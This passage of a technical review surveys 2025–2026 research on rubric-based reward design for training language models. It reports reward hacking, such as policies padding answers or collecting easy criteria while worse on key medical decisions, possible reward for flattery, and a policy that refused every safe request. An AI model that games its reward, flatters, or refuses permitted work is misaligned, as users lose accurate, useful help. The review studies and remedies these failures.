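There was no collapse in tool-calling experiments with three and four rewards, some of them near-duplicates. The length reward varied only between about 0.61 and 0.76 among answers that qualified for it, so a reversed sign could do little harm. Tone is more like the maths format, because a policy can very easily add or drop a word like "selfish".

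Whitening raised the weighted training reward by 3.8% with three rewards and 3.9% with four, compared with a method that doesn't whiten. It didn't improve accuracy on new problems. With three rewards, accuracy was 0.438 with whitening and 0.446 without. With four, it was about 0.03 lower with whitening. The two methods also normalised rewards differently, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of whitening. Olaleye and colleagues advise developers to merge near-duplicate rewards or leave them unwhitened. They also suggest setting negative weights to zero, but haven't tested this.

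They also point out that correlated rewards need no correction if each weight is the value of its reward. A developer who knows that "selfish" gets both labels and wants to subtract 0.8 for it has no double counting to fix. The sum is wrong in the running example because the developer chose 0.4 as the penalty for a rude remark without considering that one remark could incur it twice.

### Dropping related criteria together

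Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, leave a random part of each per-prompt rubric out of the reward at every training step. Their concern is that a fixed checklist gives the policy a stable target. A policy that opens every answer with a tidy summary, for example, can satisfy "well-organised" on every prompt, whatever the answer contains. If $S$ is the set of criteria that stay in, the reward is the weighted share of them that the response meets:

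$$r_S(x,y) = \frac{1}{W_S}\sum_{k \in S} w_k\, s(c_k, x, y), \qquad W_S = \sum_{k \in S} w_k$$

All responses to the same prompt face the same reduced rubric within a step, so their scores remain comparable.

Duplicate criteria weaken this method because the policy can still earn credit from one copy when the other drops out. If a requirement appears in $r$ criteria and each drops out independently with probability $f$, the requirement is absent from the reward with probability $f^r$. With two copies and a dropout rate of 50%, it is absent in 25% of steps. Yang and colleagues therefore group criteria with similar wording into blocks and drop each block as a unit, which raises this to 50%.

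However, block dropout doesn't correct the size of the penalty for a fault. If every criterion is equally likely to drop out, then on average the method only scales the differences between responses by a common factor, which GRPO, the training method used with it, removes. In the running example, the penalty for "selfish" would be 0.8 in some steps and zero in others, but the average penalties would keep the ratio of 0.8 to 0.6. A developer who wants the false claim to carry the larger penalty still has to merge the categories or change the weights.

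Dropping criteria made policies deteriorate less during long training. Without dropout, Qwen3-8B's score on a medical benchmark peaked at 31.2% and averaged 28.2% late in training, according to a stronger judge than the one that provided the training reward. Dropping about half the criteria independently raised the late average to 30.1%. On science questions, the late average was 50.4% without dropout and 57.4% with it. Yang and colleagues report that block dropout improved these scores further on both subjects and at all three model sizes, from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

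They also measured leakage, meaning how closely the surviving criteria tracked the dropped ones. Among criteria whose verdicts varied between responses, leakage fell from 41% when criteria were dropped independently to 7% when they were dropped in blocks. But the blocks in this measurement were based on the verdicts, while the blocks used in training were based on similar wording, so 7% is only a bound on what better blocks could achieve.

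For a fixed taxonomy, the developer can define "judgmental" and "insulting" as a block once, by hand. The "disallowed content" category should probably never drop out, because the reward would then fail to penalise dangerous instructions in half the steps.

### Criteria that depend on one another

Two criteria can also be related because one makes sense only if the other holds. A penalty for a missing medical disclaimer, for example, should apply only if the response gives medical advice. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, represent such relations as a graph in which an arrow runs from a condition to the criterion that depends on it. If $p_i$ is the grader's probability that criterion $i$ holds, the method replaces it with

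$$\hat q_i = p_i \prod_{j \in \mathrm{Pa}(i)} \big(\hat q_j + (1-\hat q_j)\lambda_{ji}\big)$$

where $\mathrm{Pa}(i)$ is the set of conditions for criterion $i$, and $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of credit that remains when condition $j$ fails. This share is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 when the criterion doesn't apply at all without its condition.

Suppose the developer makes "states the law correctly" a strong prerequisite for "full answer". A grader is 90% sure that a response is a full answer but only 20% sure that it states the law correctly. The response then gets credit of 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2), or about 0.32, instead of 0.9.

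An arrow of this kind lowers a score when the condition is absent, but preventing double counting requires lowering the penalty when the other label is present. The developer can do this by negating the condition. If "contains no judgmental language" is the condition for the insult penalty and $\lambda$ is 0, the graph reproduces the rule that an insult counts only when the response isn't judgmental. Lv and colleagues did not test this use.

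They compared the graph with a plain weighted sum and with hard gating, which gives no credit at all if a condition fails. The averages below cover three benchmarks, on medicine, writing and law, and three training runs:

| Model | Weighted sum | Hard gating | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.4 | 64.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 66.6 | 64.1 | 73.9 |

Hard gating did worse than ignoring the dependencies, probably because one wrong verdict on a condition cancels everything that depends on it. This matters for rules like "count the insult only if the response isn't judgmental", which also rely on a single verdict. If the grader gives probabilities instead of yes/no labels, a small mistake changes the penalty only slightly.

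### Vetoes

A veto cancels credit for the whole response. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V-Rubrics*, train a model that answers questions about images. Their per-prompt rubrics include pitfalls, such as describing an object that isn't in the picture. If $v$ is 1 when the grader confirms a pitfall and 0 otherwise, the reward for answer and rubric together is in essence

$$r = (1-v)\Big[\alpha R_{\text{ans}} + (1-\alpha)\sum_j \rho_j s_j\Big]$$

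Here $R_{\text{ans}}$ is 1 for a correct final answer, and the sum is the weighted share of positive criteria that the response meets.

A veto can't count a fault twice, because cancelling a response's credit a second time changes nothing. For the same reason, the policy gets no extra reward for fixing only one of two vetoed faults. If both "insulting" and "disallowed content" were vetoes, a helpful answer that used the word "selfish" would score the same as instructions for poisoning a dog.

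Vetoes also make false alarms more harmful. If a taxonomy has four vetoes and the grader wrongly applies each to 5% of sound responses, independently of the others, about 19% of sound responses lose all their credit. Vetoes therefore suit a few serious faults that a grader can detect reliably. Tian and colleagues report better results than from training on the final answer alone, but their comparison tests the whole method, including the positive criteria and credit for separate parts of a response, so it doesn't show how much the veto contributed.

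### Correlation as a sign of shared quality

Whitening treats correlation between criteria as repetition. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, treat it as a consequence of something useful. They borrow a model from educational testing, where pupils who answer one arithmetic question correctly tend to get others right, because all the questions measure the same ability. In their version, the response takes the pupil's place and its quality $z$ takes the place of ability. The probability that it meets criterion $j$ is

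$$P(G_j = 1 \mid z) = \Phi\big(a_j(z - b_j)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The difficulty $b_j$ is the quality at which a response has a 50% chance of meeting the criterion, and the discrimination $a_j$ sets how sharply that chance rises with quality. A neural network predicts both from the text of the prompt and the criterion. The reward is the value of $z$ that best explains all the verdicts:

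$$\hat z = \arg\max_z \Big[\sum_j \log P(G_j \mid z) - \frac{z^2}{2\sigma_z^2}\Big]$$

The last term pulls the estimate towards zero, and $\sigma_z$ controls how strongly. In a closely related version with a logistic curve, the ranking of responses depends only on the sum of $a_j$ over the criteria each response meets, so the discrimination $a_j$ acts as a weight. A criterion that agrees with the others because they all track quality therefore gets more weight, whereas whitening would give it less.

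Two categories can be correlated even when they describe different faults. Suppose a policy writes 20% of its answers carelessly. Each careless answer has a 50% chance of lacking important advice and, independently, a 50% chance of containing a factual error. In the other answers, each fault occurs 5% of the time, again independently. Over all the answers, the two faults have a correlation of 0.27. An answer with both faults should receive the full penalty for each, but whitening would reduce the combined penalty.

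The item-response model has the opposite weakness, because it assumes that verdicts are independent once the response's quality is known. This assumption holds within each group of answers in the invented case, but not for "judgmental" and "insulting", since the word "selfish" triggers both however good the rest of the response is. The model would count that word as two separate pieces of evidence of low quality.

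A developer can check whether two labels mark the same feature or separate faults with a shared cause by comparing responses that are otherwise about equally good. If the labels still tend to occur together, they probably mark the same feature, and it is appropriate to merge them or take the maximum of their scores. If the correlation disappears, the faults probably share a cause such as carelessness, and a sum or an item-response model makes sense. Reading a few dozen responses with both labels also shows whether the same passage earned both.

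Yazdani and colleagues tested how much the criteria measure the same quality by hiding one verdict and using an item-response model to predict it from the rest. For a given criterion, the model ranked a response that met it above one that didn't 65.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The criteria therefore overlap, but each also measures something the others don't. A simple average of the other verdicts did just as well on this test, although the item-response model did better when responses and criteria were ranked together.

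In training, the item-response reward beat a weighted sum by 1.7 points on average across four datasets with Qwen3.5-4B. Each condition had only one training run, so the difference could partly reflect chance. The method may be more useful for reducing the amount of grading. When it chose which criteria to judge, half the usual number was enough to come within 0.1 points of a weighted sum over the full rubric. If criteria agree because they measure the same quality, the grader can skip some of them.

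However, a single quality describes the seven categories poorly. A rude, correct answer and a polite, wrong one fail in different ways, and the developer wants the factual error to count for more than the rudeness. The item-response model uses the verdicts to estimate how informative each criterion is, so it has no setting for that preference. It is better suited to a checklist about how well an answer explains one topic than to a taxonomy that combines manners, accuracy and safety.

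### When easy criteria pay for a critical failure

A weighted sum can also fail in the opposite direction, by letting small merits make up for a serious fault. Suppose a full answer earns 1 and a partial one 0.5. A full answer with the false legal claim then scores 0.4, less than the 0.5 for a polite, correct but partial answer. If the developer adds a bonus of 0.2 for a friendly tone and only the false answer earns it, the false answer scores 0.6 and beats the partial one.

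*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this "compensation" and demonstrates it on medical questions. After training on a weighted sum of per-prompt criteria, Qwen3-4B's score on HealthBench's own detailed criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score on physician-written criteria about the key decision, which were not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When the prompt was only "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in a long text.

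The explanation is that a weighted sum pays a fixed price for each criterion, however hard it is to meet. A reminder to drink enough may earn as much as the right decision on whether the patient needs emergency care, and a small model can produce the reminder far more reliably. To test this before any training, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recorded the change in reward:

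| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria in groups | Groups with failure clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Paraphrasing alone changed the reward by about one point, and under the weighted sum the needless test and the missing advice had no effect distinguishable from that.

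The two right-hand columns show the proposed remedy. It sorts the criteria into two to five groups, and a group $g$ earns credit only if the response meets every criterion in it:

$$\text{credit}(g) = W_g \prod_{i \in g} q_i$$

Here $q_i$ is 1 if the response meets a positive criterion or avoids a fault, and 0 otherwise. The group's weight, $W_g$, is the sum of the absolute values of its criteria's weights. A failure clause adds a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that voids the group.

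Grouping criteria so that a response earns credit only if it meets all of them shifts the incentive towards the criteria the policy meets least often. Suppose a policy meets two criteria in a group 90% of the time and the third 10% of the time, independently. A small improvement on the third then raises the expected credit nine times as much as the same improvement on either of the others. But if the policy rarely meets any of the three, improving on one of them barely raises the expected credit, so large groups of hard criteria can slow learning.

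Grouping alone, with the wording unchanged, recovered about a third of the lost score on the physician criteria. Cutting the answers' length by 42% recovered almost nothing, so verbosity is an unlikely cause of the loss. With rewritten groups and failure clauses, the score on the physician criteria reached 36.8, and the score on the detailed criteria also rose, to 35.0. The remedy is partial, since the untrained model had scored 54.1, and points gained in one group can still make up for points lost in another. A language model judged all these answers, so clinicians might rate them differently.

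*MatrixReward* also replaces the plain average with a rule that rewards a response for being close to the best observed result on every criterion and far from the worst. With the same weights, this rule led to a benchmark average of 63.02, compared with 59.83 for a weighted average of the win rates.

Grouping can make double counting worse. If the developer puts "not judgmental" and "not insulting" in one group and adds their weights, a response that only criticizes politely loses the full 0.8, twice what it would lose under the plain sum. A group of overlapping categories should have the weight of one fault, here 0.4.

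### Using these results with a fixed taxonomy

Apart from the tool-calling and maths experiments, the evidence on correlated criteria and compensation comes from per-prompt rubrics. The arithmetic for the effect of a duplicated penalty, the threshold for a reversed sign and the incentives within a group also applies to a fixed taxonomy, because it depends only on the verdicts and weights. The measured gains don't apply in the same way, since nobody in these studies trained a policy on labels like "judgmental" and "insulting".

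A fixed taxonomy makes correlations easier to estimate. Every response a developer labels with it is evidence about the same 21 pairs of categories, whereas *MatrixReward* has to estimate correlations from eight responses to one prompt. The developer can also inspect each pair and set a rule for it once. In the running example, merging the tone categories or taking their maximum is simpler than whitening and completely removes the double counting.

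Compensation may be less of a problem with a short list of faults than with a long checklist of desirable items, because the policy can gain fewer easy points. It can still occur when the developer adds the penalties to a helpfulness score, as in OpenAI's rule-based rewards.

Correlations also change during training. If the policy stops insulting people, "insulting" becomes rare, and its correlation with "judgmental" has to be estimated from a handful of responses. In the maths experiment, an outdated estimate did harm within 50 steps. A developer who uses estimated correlations therefore needs to keep checking the resulting weights. With a merged category, the penalty for a rude remark stays the same.

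## How gaps in a rubric reach the trained model

Overlapping categories count the same fault twice. A rubric can also capture too little, and the policy then learns behaviour the developer never specified. This can happen when a category has too few examples or a loose definition, when every good answer gets the same label, or when a quality has no category.

### Too few bad refusals

The first policy that Mu and colleagues trained on human safety ratings refused every safe request in their evaluation set. Its safety score was perfect, so a developer who measured only safety would have missed the problem.

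The instructions called for annotators to give each request four varied responses but did not specify how many safe requests should include a refusal. Only a third of them had one. The training set had 2,679 safe requests and 2,679 that warranted a hard refusal. About 890 safe requests therefore came with a badly rated refusal, while the set contained three times as many well-rated refusals.

A reward model can learn only from the pairs in its data. Four answers of different quality to the barking question make six pairs, none of which shows that a refusal would have been worse than all four. A crude reward model might ignore the request and give one score to all refusals and another to all answers. If refusals win three comparisons with answers for every one they lose, the Bradley-Terry loss is smallest when refusals score $\ln 3$, or about 1.1 points, higher than answers. A real reward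 model also uses the request, but to learn when a refusal is wrong, it needs pairs in which refusals of safe requests lose to answers.

OpenAI's reward model gave refusals of safe requests almost the same score as helpful answers. This led the policy to refuse everything, probably because a refusal is easy to write and reliably gets that score, while an attempted answer may contain mistakes and score lower.

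The safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training data. The other 99% concerned helpfulness and, by design, included no requests for unsafe content. The reward model therefore probably learned how to treat anything resembling such a request mainly from the safety data, so that data's small share did not protect it from gaps in the rubric.

To repair the data, Mu and colleagues replaced one of the weaker responses to every safe request with a refusal from a list of about 50. The second policy, which they later compared with the rules, no longer refused everything but still refused too often. Because the requests and annotators stayed the same, this before-and-after comparison isolates the effect of the missing examples fairly well, but it doesn't test the wording of any category.

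Category labels make this gap easy to find before training. A developer can count how often responses labelled "refusal" won and lost comparisons, separately for safe and harmful requests. With rankings alone, the developer first has to identify the refusals. A grader that supplies the reward directly avoids the problem because it scores every refusal the policy writes during training, even if nobody collected a similar example.

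### A US phone number for every user

In another of OpenAI's experiments, annotators ranked responses to users who had mentioned self-harm. Some favoured responses that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which is useless to people in other countries. Mu and colleagues cite this as an example of how annotators relied on their own assumptions when the instructions were too vague.

A reward model trained on such rankings can learn to score responses higher for including the number, and the policy can then learn to give it to everyone. Mu and colleagues don't report how many annotators preferred the number or whether a trained model did this, so the example shows that the gap in the rubric affected the rankings, but not whether it affected a model's behaviour.

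Unlike with the refusals, more data would not have helped here. If all the annotators live in the United States, they may agree closely while making the same assumption in every new ranking. The developer has to change the definition, for instance to "gives a helpline in the user's country or, if the country is unknown, explains how to find one". With human data, the developer must then discard or relabel the old rankings. A grader also needs the new definition, because one that only checks whether the response "encourages the user to seek help" will accept the US number.

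### One label for every good answer

In the invented taxonomy, "full answer" covers both an adequate reply to the barking question and an excellent one that adds a draft letter to the neighbour. If the label alone determines the reward, the reward is the same for both replies.

The effect follows from the reward formula with the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The policy that maximises it satisfies

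$$\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_0(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_2 \mid x)}\; e^{(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))/\beta}$$

Two responses with equal rewards keep the relative probabilities they had before training. Suppose 40% of the starting model's answers qualify as full answers. Training can only move probability into that 40%, however long it continues, so the average answer ends up at the 80th percentile of the starting model's answers.

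Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, analyse a related case, in which the reward puts responses in the wrong order instead of tying them. They assume that the true quality of the starting model's responses is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that the reward depends only on true quality and has the same even spread. The trained policy's expected quality is then

$$\int_0^1 q(u)\, p(u)\, du, \qquad p(u) = \frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{v/\beta}\, dv}$$

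where $q(u)$ is the true quality of the responses that receive the reward $u$, and $p(u)$ measures how common such responses are after training. The exponential gives the highest rewards most of the weight. With $\beta = 0.1$, the top tenth of the scale accounts for 63% of the trained policy's responses and the bottom half for less than 1%. If the reward ranks everything correctly, expected quality is 0.90. Reversing the order of the worse half leaves it at 0.90, but reversing the better half lowers it to 0.60.

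The derivation assumes the reward depends only on quality, so it doesn't cover rewards that also favour, say, long answers at every level of quality. It also assumes that training reaches the exact optimum. Even without these assumptions, a policy produces fewer bad answers as it improves, and the distinctions between good answers matter more.

To test this, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write a rubric for each prompt and then refine it. GPT-4.1 saw two responses with the current rubric, looked for what distinguished them and added or changed criteria accordingly. The two responses came either from a merely good model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, or from a better one, Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the longer versions, this step was repeated with the two highest-scoring responses each time. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base on each set of rubrics, and GPT-4.1 compared the results with answers from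 Qwen3-8B, a stronger relative of the same model:

| Rubrics | Wins, general prompts | Wins, medical | Wins, finance | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% | 0.300 |
| Refined with one good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% | 0.291 |
| Refined with one great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% | 0.316 |
| Refined with four great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% | 0.335 |
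| Four great pairs from varied models | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% | 0.351 |

This experiment comes closest in this section to isolating the effect of a rubric's content. The policy, prompts and grader were the same in every row. The rows for one good pair and for one great pair also had the same number of refinements, and the great pair scored three to four points higher. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, but the great pair also scored higher on HealthBench, whose criteria physicians wrote. Results on a second set of general prompts are less consistent with this, with 42.24% for one great pair and only 34.7% for four. The 42.24% is identical to the finance figure, so it may be a copying error.

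Refining the rubrics helped mainly on pairs of strong answers, where the theory predicts that improvement matters. On these pairs, the unrefined rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's preference 40.3% of the time, which is below chance because ties counted as wrong. Refinement using four pairs of great answers raised this to 49.2%. On pairs of weaker answers, agreement rose only from 66.2% to 68.9%. Policies trained on the unrefined rubrics peaked early and then got worse, while those trained on the most refined rubrics held their gains until late in training.

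A fixed taxonomy can't copy the method directly, because the method produces criteria specific to each prompt. In one medical case, the criterion that separated two tied responses was whether they called for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which would be meaningless for a question about a dog. A developer could still compare pairs of responses labelled "full answer" and split the category when the same difference recurs. Another option is to leave the ranking of good answers to a preference-based reward model, as OpenAI's rule-based rewards do with the helpfulness score. *MetaRubric* (2026) extends per-prompt rubrics by revising the criteria during training in response to the policy's errors.

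### Qualities that no category covers

None of the seven invented categories concerns length, so a full answer to the barking question can run to five pages without losing any reward. If the extra pages make the answer more likely to count as complete, the policy will write them.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, observed this with per-prompt rubrics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions, using a grader that matched the majority verdict of three stronger models on 92.1% of criteria. When those three models compared the trained policy with the starting model using the rubrics, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, they preferred the starting model on 78.4%.

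The same judges read the same responses both times, so the reversal must come from the rubric rather than from careless grading. On scales from 1 to 7, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness. Judges without a rubric can also be wrong, and they may undervalue thorough medical answers.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest the balance of criteria as an explanation. About 90% of the weight rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and 8.6% for being correct or leaving something out. Listing what an answer should mention is easier than listing all the ways it might mislead or ramble. During training, the share of criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for those rewarding inclusion, and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for those rewarding correctness or omission. The explanation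 is plausible but rests on correlations, since nobody retrained the policy with a different balance of criteria. A taxonomy of faults like the invented one focuses instead on what a response should avoid, but it can penalise only the faults it lists.

In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) sorted the criteria for chat prompts into five dimensions (instruction following, factual reliability, reasoning, communication style and safety) and tracked the scores during training. As the total score of their policy, Qwen3-4B, kept rising, its score for communication style stalled, and its score on criteria about conciseness fell steadily. The average prompt also lacks criteria for some dimensions, since each prompt covers only two to five of them.

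They treat neglected and absent dimensions separately. For dimensions with few criteria, they compare the sampled responses on each dimension separately and then give every dimension equal weight. This can't help when a quality has no criterion at all. For that case they turn to a reward model trained on general human preferences, which may have picked up qualities that the rubric's author left out. Simply adding its score would reward the qualities in the rubric twice, so they first remove the part that the rubric already predicts. With one rubric dimension $d$ and a preference score $p$, both standardised and with a correlation of $\rho$, the remainder is

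$$u = \frac{p - \rho\, d}{\sqrt{1 - \rho^2}}$$

Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and a padded answer scores 1 on the rubric but only 0.2 on preference. The expected preference score, given its rubric score, is 0.8. The remainder is (0.2 − 0.8)/0.6, or −1, so the answer loses reward for padding, which no criterion covers.

Xia and colleagues tested the resulting policies on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult chat prompts. These are averages over the last third of training:

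| Reward | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| Rubric alone | 67.4 |
| Rubric with dimensions balanced | 72.5 |
| Preference model alone | 77.1 |
| Balanced rubric plus preference score | 78.1 |
| The same with the overlap removed | 79.6 |

Most of the improvement came from the preference model, which alone beat the rubric by almost ten points. Removing the overlap added about 1.5 points. This also removed correlations among the rubric's own dimensions, so the gain can't be attributed solely to recovering missing qualities. Arena-Hard is also a favourable test for a reward based on preferences, because it scores a model by how often its answers win comparisons.

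The remainder, the part of the preference model's score that the rubric's criteria don't predict, also contains that model's errors. If the model gives flattering responses higher scores, the remainder will reward the policy for flattery, since no criterion accounts for it. A developer with a fixed taxonomy might do better to read the responses for which the remainder is unusually high or low. Those responses could reveal a missing category, which the developer can then define and check.

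### Measuring unintended rewards

A quality that nobody listed can also earn a reward by accident. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) measured this in *SEAL* with labels added after the fact. They studied two small open reward models and a public set of 160,800 preference pairs, which the AI company Anthropic had collected to make models helpful and harmless. One model had learned only from other data, such as comparisons of summaries, and the other had also learned from Anthropic's pairs.

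GPT-4 Turbo labelled the responses for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were intended. The other 17, including eloquence and a positive tone, were features that a reward model might pick up unintentionally. Revel and colleagues then fitted the regression

$$r(x,y) = \alpha_x + \sum_\tau \beta_\tau\, t_\tau(x,y) + \varepsilon$$

where $t_\tau$ is 1 if the response has feature $\tau$ and 0 otherwise, $\alpha_x$ absorbs whatever depends on the prompt, and $\varepsilon$ is the error. They call $\beta_\tau$ the feature imprint. It estimates how many points a feature adds to the score when the prompt and all the other labels stay the same.

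Training on Anthropic's pairs raised the imprint of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09, on a scale where scores ranged from about −8.5 to 6.2. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The reward model had evidently learned to favour eloquent text from the earlier data, and training on the new pairs only partly reversed this.

The trained reward model still scored the rejected response higher in 26% of pairs. Some of these errors probably come from problems in the data. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice in only 34% of the pairs that the reward model got wrong both before and after training, compared with 86% of those the reward model got right both times. A rewriting test gave more direct evidence that the reward model was rewarding something unintended. A language model changed the tone of 1% of the pairs while keeping the meaning, and the share that the reward model ranked correctly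 dropped from 74% to 71%. When the preferred response became less positive, the odds of a new error rose by about 13%.

The imprints depend on GPT-4 Turbo's labels, some of which changed when other models labelled the data. A regression also can't fully separate eloquence from unlabelled qualities that accompany it. The researchers changed the training data rather than a rubric and didn't train a policy, so the results cover only how preferences affect the reward model. The method still suits category rubrics well. A developer who already has labels for "judgmental" and "factual error" can add a few for features that should not matter, such as length or cheerfulness, and check whether the reward model rewards them.

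### When OpenAI replaced "refuse or comply"

Gaps like these are accidental, but developers also change their categories on purpose. OpenAI's older safety training sorted requests into those the model should answer and those it should refuse, which left no place for a response that helps in general terms but omits the dangerous details. Yuan and colleagues illustrate this weakness with two requests for the same technical details about setting off pyrotechnics from a distance. OpenAI's o3 gave the figures when the wording sounded neutral and refused outright when it sounded suspicious.

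Safe completions, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, add an option between a full answer and a refusal. The example responses now come in three kinds: a direct answer, a safe completion that stays general, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. Under the rewritten policy on crime, the test is whether the response would make the harm materially easier, rather than whether the user asks for advice on wrongdoing. For instance, the model may answer a question about car thieves' methods with a broad overview of well-known techniques.

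Yuan and colleagues compared two models similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training, and also compared o3 with GPT-5. For 2,000 requests related to crime, people rated the safety of each response without seeing OpenAI's policy and chose the more helpful of two:

| | Refusal training | Safe completions | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Chosen as more helpful | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

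The new training also made the remaining failures milder. In the controlled pair, the share of responses that people rated as clearly unsafe fell by a third. In the automatic evaluation, however, the new model was slightly less safe than the refusal-trained one on openly malicious requests about crime.

The difference between o3 and GPT-5 can't be attributed to the categories, because the two models also differ in architecture, training data and general ability. The controlled pair rules out these causes, but its safety training changed in several ways. The example responses followed three patterns instead of two, and the reward became the product of safety and helpfulness, where before it had depended on whether the model refused correctly. If the refusal-trained model also followed the older policy on crime, the policy wording differed too. The comparison therefore shows the combined effect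 of these changes, not the effect of the new categories alone. Training a third model on the new response types with the old reward would help separate the effect of the response types from that of the reward.

Part of the measured gain in helpfulness also comes from how the scale assigns points. The automatic grader gave a bare refusal 1 point out of 4, safety advice 2, and useful alternatives 3. On malicious requests, the new model scored more than a point higher, which it could do just by adding alternatives to its refusals. The human comparisons are better evidence because those raters had no instructions on how many points to give a refusal.

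A method can add alternatives while keeping the distinction between refusing and complying. *ALTSTEER* (2026) does this by steering the model, during generation, towards refusals that include an explanation and offer something constructive.
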